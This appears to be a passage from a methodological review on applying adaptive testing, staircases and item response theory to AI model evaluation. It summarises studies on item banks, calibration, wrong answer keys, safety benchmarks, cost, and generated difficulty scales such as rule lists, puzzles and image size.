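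| Slope per doubling | Information per item, fixed | Information per item, adaptive | Saving | Items for a standard error of a quarter doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 8 times | 128 fixed, 16 adaptive |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 2 times | 512 fixed, 256 adaptive |

A shallow slope therefore hurts twice. Both tests need many more items, and the adaptive test keeps less of its advantage.

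The formula leaves out the items needed to find the threshold. Halving a range of 16 doublings until it is one doubling wide takes about four items, so the steep example needs about 20 items instead of 16, and the saving drops from a factor of 8 to a little over 6. These opening items matter less in longer tests.

It also assumes that the threshold is well inside the range. If a model's threshold is at the top of the range, half of the informative region lies beyond the hardest item, so the fixed battery gives half as much information and the saving doubles. If the threshold is beyond the hardest item, neither test can measure it well.

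The range R depends on what the evaluator already knows. Someone testing a new version of a familiar model may be confident that its threshold lies within a particular range of four doublings. A fixed battery covering only that range would need only about twice as many items as an adaptive test at the steep slope, and about 8% more at the shallow one.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody succeeds by guessing. Guessing makes both tests longer but hardly changes the ratio of their lengths. With four answer options, it removes 40% of the information from the ideal adaptive test and 46% from the evenly spread battery.

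### Choosing from a bank of items

Most AI benchmarks consist of written questions, which have no physical measure of difficulty like the loudness of a tone. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty from the answers of models that have already taken the test. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

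where d is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. (IRT texts usually write b for difficulty, but b is the slope in this section.) Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Discrimination is the slope of the item's own curve, so it says how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

To calibrate a bank, researchers collect many models' right and wrong answers and find the model abilities and the item difficulties and discriminations that best fit those answers. They then freeze the item values, so only a new model's ability remains to be estimated.

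Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) uses the calibrated bank in a loop. The program starts with a provisional ability, gives the model the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability, marks the answer and updates the estimate. It stops after a set number of items or once the standard error is small enough. The information in an item is a²P(1 − P), so discrimination counts heavily. Suppose the current estimate is 0 and the bank has three items left:

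| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 |

The program picks B, even though A matches the model's ability exactly and the model will probably fail B. The saving from CAT can therefore be larger than bR/4, which assumes that every item has the same slope. At the threshold, an item with twice the usual discrimination gives as much information as four ordinary items.

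Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing*, compare adaptive selection to binary search. If a system passes an item of difficulty 0.6 and fails one of difficulty 0.8, the next item's difficulty should lie between the two. The comparison leaves out chance, since one failure near the threshold is weak evidence. Zhuang and colleagues predict that adaptive testing will become the norm for evaluating AI.

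CAT differs from a staircase mainly in that it draws its items from a bank. The bank contains only the items somebody wrote, it may have few at the difficulty the test requires, and each item is normally used only once per test. An item's difficulty rating also reflects only how a particular group of test takers did on it, and the order of difficulty might change with a different group.

### What the studies measured

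Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested CAT on models in training. They calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 language models and then followed six other models through 61 to 94 saved stages of training each. Their comparison separates the effect of reporting an IRT ability instead of a percentage correct from the effect of choosing items adaptively.

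| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Rank distance is the error in predicting a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. IRT scoring produced most of the improvement in rank distance, and with 500 items the choice of items no longer mattered. Variation is how much the score jumps between successive stages of training, relative to overall progress. Adaptive selection produced most of the improvement in variation, and 10 adaptively selected items gave about as smooth a curve as 500 random ones. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects,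 the full method beat random sampling on both measures with fifty times fewer items.

Training is a favourable case for an adaptive test, because the same model goes from near-random to competent answers and R is large. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test at a fixed precision, it took around 20 items early in one model's training and more than 80 midway.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests finished models with a system called ATLAS. ATLAS draws on the results of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard and uses a version of IRT that allows for guessing. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3. Estimates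 from a random sample of 100 items were off by 0.240.

That result also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. In this setting, ATLAS stopped once its calculated standard error reached 0.1. If that figure were right, the average error would have been about 0.08, half of what Li and colleagues measured. The calculation treats the item values as exact and assumes that a model's answers to different items are related only through its ability. Evaluators should therefore check the stated precision against full-bank results before relying on it.

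*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models on an unpublished bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese medical examination, calibrated on more than 40,000 students. Each model took both the full bank and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 items on average, and its ability estimates correlated with the full-bank estimates at 0.988. Both tests ranked the 38 models in the same order. Other studies are unlikely to get identical rankings, because many neighbouring models were less than 0.05 apart and some of them should have swapped places with a standard error of 0.3.

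Summaries, translations and open-ended answers usually get a score on a continuous scale instead of a pass or fail. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended IRT to such scores. They kept the logistic curve for the expected score μ and set the variance around it to kμ(1 − μ), where k describes how noisy the scoring is. They also changed the goal from measuring each model to ranking several. Their program calculates a confidence level for the order of each pair of neighbours in the ranking, and uses further items only on the uncertain pairs. With 2% of the items, its ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75 with the ranking from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for a random sample of the same size. This means that it put roughly 88% of pairs in the right order instead of 81%. The orderings it reported as confident were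 right 99% of the time, but it declared about half of all pairs tied, twice as many as the full data justified.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) took on the harder problem of predicting how a model would do on tasks it had not been tested on. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. For each new model, their program chose 16 items and predicted the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Using 128 items only brought the error below 6 points.

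### Fewer items than what?

Savings of 98% or 99% are usually relative to the full benchmark. Much of the saving comes from the benchmark's size, since it may have far more items than are needed to measure one ability. A random sample would also be much shorter. Comparing the adaptive test with a random sample that gives the same precision shows how many items adaptive selection itself saves.

Zheng and colleagues compared adaptive and random item selection using simulated test takers. To reach a standard error of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 items and random selection needed 89, about 1.5 times as many. Both tests used only a small fraction of the 2,815 items in the bank. The saving from adaptive selection is modest, as expected in theory, because the item difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.2, which makes most items equally suitable and leaves little to gain from choosing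 among them.

Two studies also tested adaptive selection on safety benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Hofmann and colleagues to six benchmarks that check, for example, whether models refuse harmful requests. They aimed for a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptive items out of 5,694 were enough. They report savings in items of at least 80% wherever adaptive selection reached the target. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers eight benchmarks and 192 models. On several of these benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items.

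The table makes these results comparable. The figures for Li and colleagues and for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are estimates that assume a random sample's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its size.

| Test | Adaptive items | Random items for similar precision | Saving over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bank, simulated (Zheng and colleagues) | 58 | 89 | 1.5 times |
| HellaSwag (Li and colleagues) | 41 | about 230 | 5.7 times |
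| WinoGrande (Li and colleagues) | 70 | about 115 | 1.7 times |
| Several safety benchmarks (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | 10 | 15 to 23 | 1.5 to 2.3 times |
| AIR-Bench 2024 (Spagliardi and colleagues) | 6 | at most 38 | at most 6 times |
| HarmBench (Spagliardi and colleagues) | 17 | 17 or fewer | none |

For finished models, random sampling mostly needed between 1.5 and 6 times as many items as adaptive selection. The ratio depends on how error is measured. In Li and colleagues' results for HellaSwag, it was 5.7 using error in ability, but about 3.5 using error in percentage correct.

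On one benchmark, SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random selection. A random sample of about 556 of its 11,435 multiple-choice questions reached the target correlation, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Adaptive selection did better than random selection in very short tests, so the items with the highest estimated information under the IRT model apparently gave a good rough ranking but did not closely reproduce the ranking from the full benchmark.

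Spagliardi and colleagues propose checking how much discrimination varies between items before choosing a method. If a few items discriminate very well and most do poorly, an adaptive program can benefit by selecting the better ones. The check is only a rule of thumb. It suggested a moderate gain on HarmBench, where there was none, and a small one on a benchmark where adaptive selection clearly helped.

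### Models stronger than the calibration set

Evaluators most want to test new models, which are often stronger than every model used to calibrate the item bank. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark score from a subset of items, on 19 benchmarks. A random sample combined with a simple regression beat most of the specialised methods. All of the methods relied on the new model resembling the old ones, and their accuracy dropped markedly when the new model was stronger than those used for calibration. Few then beat the average score on a random sample.

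*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result from a stricter test. The researchers calibrated on the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested on the strongest 30%. A random sample outperformed every method except one, which Zhang and colleagues had designed for this problem and which uses a random sample to correct its predictions.

These studies address the broader problem of predicting scores from subsets of items, but CAT depends on the same kind of calibration. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if no model in the calibration set answered certain items correctly, the fit gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach these items, and the difficulty estimates won't separate the moderately hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. The researchers recommend recalibrating regularly with newer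 models.

Accuracy falls less when the tested models differ more mildly from the calibration models. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random and 0.091 when they held out an entire family with a different architecture. Balkır and colleagues also held out whole families, and their adaptive ranking still had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for random sampling. But a later model or one from another company isn't necessarily stronger than the calibration models, so these tests don't establish how accurate adaptive selection is for the most capable systems.

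A bank calibrated on people avoids dependence on older models, but it can lack items hard enough for the strongest ones. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, had an ability of 2.25, while the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44. On the adaptive test, o1 took 73 items and got 90% right, about the same as on the full bank. Items matched to its ability would have brought its score closer to 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose ability was near the middle of the bank, got 57% right and needed only 23 items.

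Calibration also costs money. Balkır and colleagues estimate that it pays for itself after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. Spagliardi and colleagues advise against calibrating for one-off evaluations and small benchmarks. For a new test, there may be no earlier results to calibrate on. In such cases, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) suggests the simpler method of leaving the items as they are and stopping the run once the data are sufficient. This needs no item bank but loses the benefit of choosing items near the threshold.

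### Wrong answer keys

Some benchmark items have a wrong answer in the key, so correct responses to them are marked as errors. In a test of 40 well-targeted items with a discrimination of 1, one wrongly marked answer moves the ability estimate by about 0.1, or a third of its standard error. With 4,000 such items, it moves the estimate by 0.001. The longer test will contain more wrong keys, so their average effect may be the same, but they will affect all models about equally. In a short adaptive test, one model may get an item with a wrong key that another model doesn't get.

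CAT rarely selects wrongly keyed items. Strong models tend to "fail" these items, so the items separate strong from weak models badly and get a low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues checked this against a hand-corrected version of MMLU. A random sample of 100 items contained 0.75 wrongly keyed ones on average, and an adaptive sample contained 0.01.

IRT can also find wrong answer keys before testing starts. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted seven benchmarks with a version of IRT that puts an upper limit on the probability of success, like the lapse rate in a psychometric function. For each item, they compared a curve on which the strongest models nearly always match the key with one on which they never do. If the second curve fits better, the key is suspect. Among nearly 21,000 items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong keys. Some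 errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark, such as rewarding the shorter answer, and others were copied from older datasets.

GPT-5.4 used the judgments of several strong models to determine which answer keys were actually wrong, so a mistake shared by all strong models would look like an error in the key. The same ambiguity affects the hardest items in a bank, because the items that no model has answered "correctly" include both very hard items and items with wrong keys. People should check these items by hand, since an adaptive test will give many of them to a model stronger than those in the calibration set.

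### Seeing the same items again

A program that always chooses the most informative item will choose the same ones repeatedly. In the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, the first item was always the same. Balkır and colleagues warn that if developers learn which items carry the most weight, they can train a model on those items without improving the ability they are meant to measure. The items may also end up in training data by accident after enough use.

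ATLAS limits the reuse of items across tests by choosing at random among the five most informative items. No item appeared in more than 12% of the tests, and any two models' tests shared between 11 and 23% of their items on average. Choosing at random reduces precision only slightly if the top five items are almost equally informative. It works less well at the easy and hard ends of an item bank, where there may be only a few suitable items.

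Zheng and colleagues used a private bank so that the models could not have seen the questions in training. An adaptive test also shows the company behind a model far fewer questions at a time, an average of 37 in that study compared with 2,815 in the full bank. This may be as valuable as the cost saving for a bank that has to stay secret for years.

### More than one ability

A single ability score makes sense only if one ability explains most of the differences between models, which isn't the case for safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three separate abilities, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless ones. If an evaluator puts both kinds of item in one bank, a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses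 nothing could get similar scores.

Adaptive selection can make this worse, because the program chooses items by how well they measure the main ability. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that an adaptive subset may no longer represent the full benchmark. A mathematics test might drop geometry if the algebra items better separate strong models from weak ones.

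One remedy is to set a quota for each topic, and another is to estimate several abilities at once. In the model that Krumdick and colleagues used, every item depends on one general ability and, to varying degrees, on three others. Their program picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty in the predictions for the target tasks. This method predicted performance on unseen tasks better than a single-ability model did. Hofmann and colleagues, however, found that a separate single-ability scale for each benchmark worked better than a multidimensional model. Krumdick's group wanted to predict results on many unfamiliar tasks, while Hofmann's wanted to measure each benchmark well.

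But more abilities require more data, and neither approach helps with rare failures. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts on which 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. An adaptive test could recover the models' ranking reasonably well from 51 prompts, but those might not include the few that make a generally safe model fail. Someone who needs to know whether any such prompts exist will still have to run the whole set.

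### Cost and waiting time

Adaptive tests could save less money than the drop in item count suggests, because items differ in cost and strong models get harder ones, which may cost more to run. When Krumdick and colleagues ran GPT-4o, an average item from a set of puzzles about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as a question about world religions.

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is small for multiple-choice questions. The reasoning model o1 used about 1,030 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per item in the adaptive test, compared with 800 on the full bank. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, used about 250 per item in both. The adaptive test still cut o1's total token use by 97%. For tasks that take hours to run, the difference in resources used by easy and hard items could matter much more.

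The remedy is to choose the item with the most information per expected token. An item with an information value of 0.15 that takes 100 tokens is then a better choice than one with a value of 0.25 that takes 1,000. With this rule, Krumdick and colleagues cut the tokens needed for an average error of 7 percentage points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items that take the fewest tokens didn't work, because many of them provide little information.

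Using fewer items does not necessarily shorten the wait for results. An adaptive test has to mark each answer before it can choose the next item, whereas an evaluator can send all the items of a fixed battery to a model at once and wait only for the slowest answer. Zheng and colleagues report that the average testing time fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes, but the time per item was similar in both tests, which suggests that the full bank also ran largely one item at a time. With enough parallel connections, the full bank might have finished first, though it would have used about 60 times as many tokens.

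Sending items in batches is a compromise between a fixed battery and a fully adaptive test. The program chooses several items, sends them together and updates its estimate when all the answers are in. The earlier example of 16 doublings and a slope of 2 gives a rough estimate of how much information this loses. Suppose the program sends 24 items in three batches of eight. It spreads the first batch evenly over the range and places each later batch at the current estimate. The three batches together yield about 13 units of information, compared with 3 for a fixed battery of 24 items and 24 for a perfect adaptive test. The evaluator therefore gets more than half of the ideal information after waiting three times instead of 24. Testing several models side by side also keeps the equipment busy while any one test is between answers.

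Another option is to use the calibrated bank to choose one short set of informative items and give that same set to every model. The items can then all run in parallel. On AIR-Bench 2024, Spagliardi and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.88 from six fixed items, compared with 0.91 from six adaptive ones and 0.73 from six random ones. Most of the gain over random selection there came from knowing which items are informative, and adapting them to each model added little.

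A fixed set is riskier when the new models differ from the calibration set. Balkır and colleagues tested a fixed set on model families not used in calibration. It ranked them perfectly on five of nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. On two others, both from a truthfulness test, it roughly reversed the order. The adaptive test produced fewer perfect rankings but got both of those mostly right, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.87.

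## What could take the place of letter size in a test of an AI system?

FrACT can draw a ring of any size on demand. Two rings of the same size differ only in where the gap is, so they are interchangeable. The program places the gap, so it can check the answer. Smaller rings are harder to read, and the sizes range from ones almost everyone can read to ones nobody can.

A staircase needs these properties from any difficulty scale:

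1. Fresh items at every level. A staircase keeps returning to the levels near the threshold and would soon use up a fixed stock of questions there.
2. Exchangeable items. Two items of the same stated difficulty must give the same chance of success. Otherwise a success may only mean that the item was easy for its level.
3. A computed answer key. The next level depends on the last score, so a marking error makes the next item too easy or too hard, and a human marker would hold up every trial.
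4. Success that falls steadily as difficulty rises.
5. A range that covers the whole fall, from near-certain success down to the guess rate.

A calibrated item bank has a limited stock of items and depends on earlier models. A program that generates items at a chosen level could avoid both problems, provided that its settings control the difficulty.

### Counting instructions

The number of instructions in a prompt looks like a natural scale, since a tester can always add one more. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to use this scale and finds that most of them also change the task as they add instructions.

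Tests by Harada and colleagues show problems with using the number of instructions as a measure of difficulty. When the only style rule was to keep lines of code under 80 characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With five other style rules in force, the figures fell to 2% and 20%. All the rules apply to the same piece of code, so each new rule can make the others harder to follow. Instructions also differ in difficulty. GPT-4o's success with single formatting instructions ranged from 62% to 100%, so the difficulty of a set of six depends on which six it contains. Scores also depend on how the answers are marked. With ten instructions, 21% of answers were marked as following all of them when a program did the marking, compared with 66% when a language model did.

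In IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, a model writes a business report that must include every word on a list of up to 500. A program can check for the words, but some fit the topic better than others. The maximum of 500 is also too low, because the best model still included 68% of the words at that level.

Memory tests offer a better substitute for letter size. In one by Wang and Sun, a model reads a stream of updates to named keys and then gives the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two keys and less than 5% of the time with 46. The items consist of random words and the program has the correct answers, so the number of keys comes close to meeting all five requirements. But the test measures how much a model can keep track of, which may differ from how many instructions it can carry out.

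### Replacing words

Kutomanov's own test uses the simplest instruction possible, a rule such as "lake -> stone". The model must copy a text and replace every "lake" with "stone". The text is a meaningless string of one-syllable nouns, ten to a line, from a vocabulary of 2,220 words. A program sets the number of rules, the number of different words in the text and how often each word occurs. The replacement words never appear in the original text, so no rule affects another. The program checks the answer line by line, so one missing word doesn't make everything after it count as wrong.

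Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 2,958 requests containing 642,430 words to replace in total. Each text had between 20 and 10,240 words, and each list had between 1 and 256 rules. The measurement took under six hours and would have cost $6.03 at list price.

The results are in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95% and 5 means 99.3%.

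| Change in the task | Effect on the logit of a correct replacement |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of rules | −0.43 |
| Using a rule in 65th to 128th place instead of the first | −1.05 |
| Going from rare replacements to replacing every word | −9.35 |
| Doubling the length of a text that is already long | −1.60 at the start of the answer |
| Doubling a word's distance from the start, deep in the answer | −2.67 |

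Text length limits how well the model does at the start of its answer, and position limits how well it does later. Success at any point depends mostly on the lower limit, so the two effects don't simply add together.

Even these items are not fully exchangeable, because requests with the same load differed in difficulty, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 logits. At a load where 95% of all replacements are correct, a typical request has 99.3% correct, but about one request in 40 has 53% or fewer. Replacements within a request therefore can't count as independent trials. With this much variation, an average request of 217 replacements gives about as much information about the 50% level as two independent trials.

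### What "37 rules" means

The main result is that GPT-4o mini has an "instruction capacity" of about 37 or 38 rules, give or take about six, at 95% success. If every word needs replacing, the figure is 18 or 19. The calculation does not give a threshold, although the abstract's description of capacity as the number of rules the model holds at a given success rate sounds like one.

Kutomanov calculates capacity from an ideal state, the start of the answer to a short text with few replacements, where the fitted logit is 18.8. For a typical request, an overall success rate of 95% corresponds to a logit of 5.0, so the logit can fall by 13.8. Each added rule lowers it by one amount for making the list longer and by another for the rule's own place in the list. The capacity is the number of rules at which these reductions add up to 13.8.

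But a replacement uses only one rule. By the same fitted laws, a replacement under the last of 37 rules loses about 2.2 logits to the list's length and 0.6 to the rule's position, leaving a logit of 16, which is almost perfect success. Even with 128 rules the loss is only about 4 logits, so in the ideal state success would not fall to 95% anywhere in the tested range. Kutomanov acknowledges that the capacity is not the number of rules at which success on a single replacement falls to 95%.

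No real task with 37 rules matches the ideal state. If only one word in sixteen is replaced, 37 rules require a text of at least 592 words, which is long enough for length to matter. The capacity may still be useful for comparing models measured in the same way, but a staircase that added rules until success fell to 95% would not arrive at 37.

The failures in the data came mainly from dense replacements and long texts. In one comparison with eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half the replacements correctly with eight different words and almost all of them with 64, even though the second text was longer.

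### What a staircase would have found

Kutomanov used an adaptive program that chose the 1,890 combinations of settings based on earlier results rather than from a fixed grid of loads. The program's rules are unpublished, so other researchers can't apply the same selection method to another model, though they can recompute the results from the published data.

A simple staircase would hold the text length and the share of replaced words constant, vary the number of rules, and return one threshold for that combination of length and share. It would not have shown that the share of replaced words matters more than the number of rules, which Kutomanov found only by comparing tasks with the same number of rules.

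It would also be slow, because doubling a list of 37 rules lowers the logit for the last rule by only about 0.8, which is small compared with the variation between requests. Finding a threshold with a standard error of a quarter of a doubling would take about 140 requests, even if each request's success rate were known exactly.

Text length would be a much more efficient scale. GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text in 995 requests, about a third of the total, by skipping, merging or adding lines or by stopping early. Each doubling of the text's length multiplied the odds of this by about 11, while the number of rules made no difference. A staircase could score each answer by whether the model kept its place. With a slope of 2.4 logits per doubling, about 11 requests at the threshold would give the same precision as the 140 above. According to the fitted law, the 50% point is at roughly 190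 words when every word needs replacing and 3,900 when one in sixteen does.

That staircase would measure how well a model keeps its place in a text, though, not how many rules it can follow. The scoring also makes the two hard to separate, because it counts every word to be replaced at or after the point where the model lost its place as an error, even if the model still had the rule right. About 180,000 of the words to be replaced, or 28%, fell into this group.

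Staircases would be most useful once a full study has shown which settings matter. Kutomanov estimates that a full measurement of the most expensive current models would cost about $9,500 and take 112 hours, while repeat measurements along selected lines should cost at most a tenth as much.

### Puzzles that can grow

A program can also generate reasoning puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) built generators for counting, logic, arithmetic stories and travel planning, with settings that make a puzzle longer without requiring a new kind of reasoning. In one task, the model counts how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph. The table gives the share of problems solved for the longer paragraphs.

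| Words to count | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 35% | 25% | 30% |

These models are old now, but the generator can make harder items as models improve. The table doesn't reach o1's limit, for example, but o1 solved fewer than 40% of problems that had at least three words and paragraphs more than ten times as long.

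Malek and colleagues gave each model 20 problems per setting, with five attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model needs only a 13% chance of success on each attempt to solve half the problems. A threshold for an AI system should therefore be reported with the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

One explanation Malek and colleagues give for the failures is that small errors accumulate. If a model makes an independent error at each step with a constant probability, and any error spoils the answer, then doubling the number of steps squares the probability of success. A puzzle length with 50% success becomes one with 25% when doubled and 71% when halved. The slope of the curve at 50% success is about one logit per doubling for every model, whatever its error rate. A staircase would then need about 70 items at the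 50% level to estimate the threshold with a standard error of a quarter of a doubling. If a model's curve is much steeper, something other than accumulated errors must be contributing, such as a limit on how much text the model can handle.

### When the easier item is harder

Malek and colleagues also show how the fourth requirement can fail. They took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some thought. In the edited version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so these can pair off and all turn maroon.

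The models did well on the famous original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, often repeating the reasoning for the original. Every model did better when the easy puzzle appeared in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams, so memory of the original was at least part of the problem. Removing the logical difficulty from an item can therefore make it harder for a language model.

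A staircase can go wrong on a scale like this. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of the easiest items, 90% of the middling ones and 30% of the hardest. A one-up one-down staircase looks for the level where the model succeeds 50% of the time, and here there are two such levels. Near the harder one, the staircase works normally, because failures lead back to items that the model can do. Near the easier one, a failure leads to an even easier item, on which the model is more likely to fail again, so the staircase can get stuck at the bottom of the scale. A test that opens with the easiest items, as most do, starts in the range where this can happen.

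Fitting a curve doesn't fully solve this either. In simulations by Chopin and colleagues, errors were large when a method assumed that success fell steadily, and one variant of Psi that allowed for a peak produced false thresholds. With a new difficulty scale, it is safer to run some items at fixed levels across the whole range first and check that success falls as difficulty rises.

### Letting a model set the difficulty

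A tester can measure a puzzle's difficulty directly instead of assuming that larger puzzles are harder. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *NOLLI* for 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean. They adjusted each puzzle generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 75% of the Easy items, 50% of the Medium ones and 25% of the Hard ones, to within 10 percentage points. A program checks that every puzzle has exactly one solution.

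In 7 of the 15 types, the obvious measure of size did not increase from Easy to Hard. One puzzle asks for the Korean word for a relative at the end of a chain of family relationships. The Easy chains have four or five links and the Hard ones two or three, yet Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 77% on Easy to 31% on Hard. The Hard version has far more irrelevant dialogue and relies more on fine distinctions between Korean kinship terms. A staircase that used chain length as its scale would have moved in the wrong direction.

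The order of the three levels mostly carried over to other models. Choi and colleagues tested 12 models that could solve at least some of the puzzles, and accuracy fell from Easy to Hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. Most of the rest were ties. Newly generated items were also about as difficult as the old ones. Of 24 new sets, 20 stayed within the target range for the reference model, and the other four missed it by at most 7 points.

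Success rates carried over less well to other models. Gemini 3 Flash, the reference model, solved about half of the code-breaking puzzles in both languages because Choi and colleagues had calibrated them that way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74% of the English puzzles but only 6% of the Korean ones, which require splitting Korean syllables into letters and putting them back together. Qwen3.5-27B solved none of the Korean puzzles at any level. Items that are equally hard for the reference model can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for another model, so a staircase should stay within one type of puzzle and one language.

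The difficulty range is also too short for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% over the three levels, so it must have solved at least 55% of the Hard items on average, even if it solved every Easy and Medium one. A staircase targeting 50% accuracy would reach the top of the scale on most tasks, so the generators would need harder settings.

### A ladder used in training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, provide more evidence that difficulty has to be measured. They tried to predict which generated picture questions a model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's own predictions scored about 0.50 and a program's predictions scored 0.58 to 0.61. Predictions based on the measured accuracy of other models scored 0.72 to 0.82.

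Their sets of generated questions, graded by difficulty, come close to what a staircase needs. One set consists of geometry problems with one to five linked steps. Early in training, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, solved 94% of the one-step problems, then 57%, 32%, 14% and 7% as the number of steps rose, which covers most of the range from always right to always wrong. An independent recalculation agreed with all 3,881 answers of this type.

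A-RSI is a method for training models, and its main version draws new training questions at random. Liu and colleagues compared it with alternatives, including one that works much like a staircase. After each round of training, the program tests the model on separate questions. It moves up a level if the model solves at least 80% of them, moves down if the model solves 20% or fewer, and otherwise stays at the same level. Half of the next training questions come from the chosen level and the rest from the levels on either side.

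This rule keeps the training questions at a suitable difficulty, but it doesn't estimate a threshold, because many levels can satisfy it. Unlike an up-down staircase, it stops changing the difficulty once it reaches any of them. With the five success rates above, a program that started at the bottom would stop at the second level, where the model solves 57%, and one that started at the top would stop at the third, where the model solves 32%.

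The ladder did not clearly help training either. After eight rounds, the model trained with the ladder scored 60.6 on a set of benchmarks, while the model trained with the main method, which used a quarter as many new questions, scored 61.1. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, and nearly identical runs elsewhere in the study differed by more than a point.

Among the studies described here, the ladder most closely resembles a staircase, but its purpose is to choose training material. None of the evaluations reports using an up-down staircase to measure a model's threshold.

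### How small can a picture be?

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, allow a more direct comparison with FrACT. In *The Last Visible Pixel*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) tested these models on FineSightBench, a benchmark with letters, shapes and objects 4 to 48 pixels across. Recognition improved with size up to about 12 pixels and then levelled off. The models still had difficulty counting the targets, putting them in order and judging their positions at larger sizes. A size staircase would suit the recognition tasks, but in the others, failures on large targets would distort the threshold, as a high lapse rate does in a person.

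A target's size in pixels means little without the size of the whole image, just as a printed letter's size means little without the viewing distance. The model divides an image into small squares and turns each one, or a small group of them, into an image token. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a target should span about 1.5 tokens, which is 48 pixels for GPT and Qwen models and 42 for Claude. Enlarging an image can bring a target up to this size, but it can't add detail that the original lacks. A tester should therefore hold constant the size at which images reach the model and report thresholds in tokens as well as pixels.

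The gap between 12 and 48 pixels also shows how much a threshold depends on the task. FineSightBench includes simple recognition, while the rule of thumb comes from work on finding symbols in floor plans, where similar symbols can be close together.

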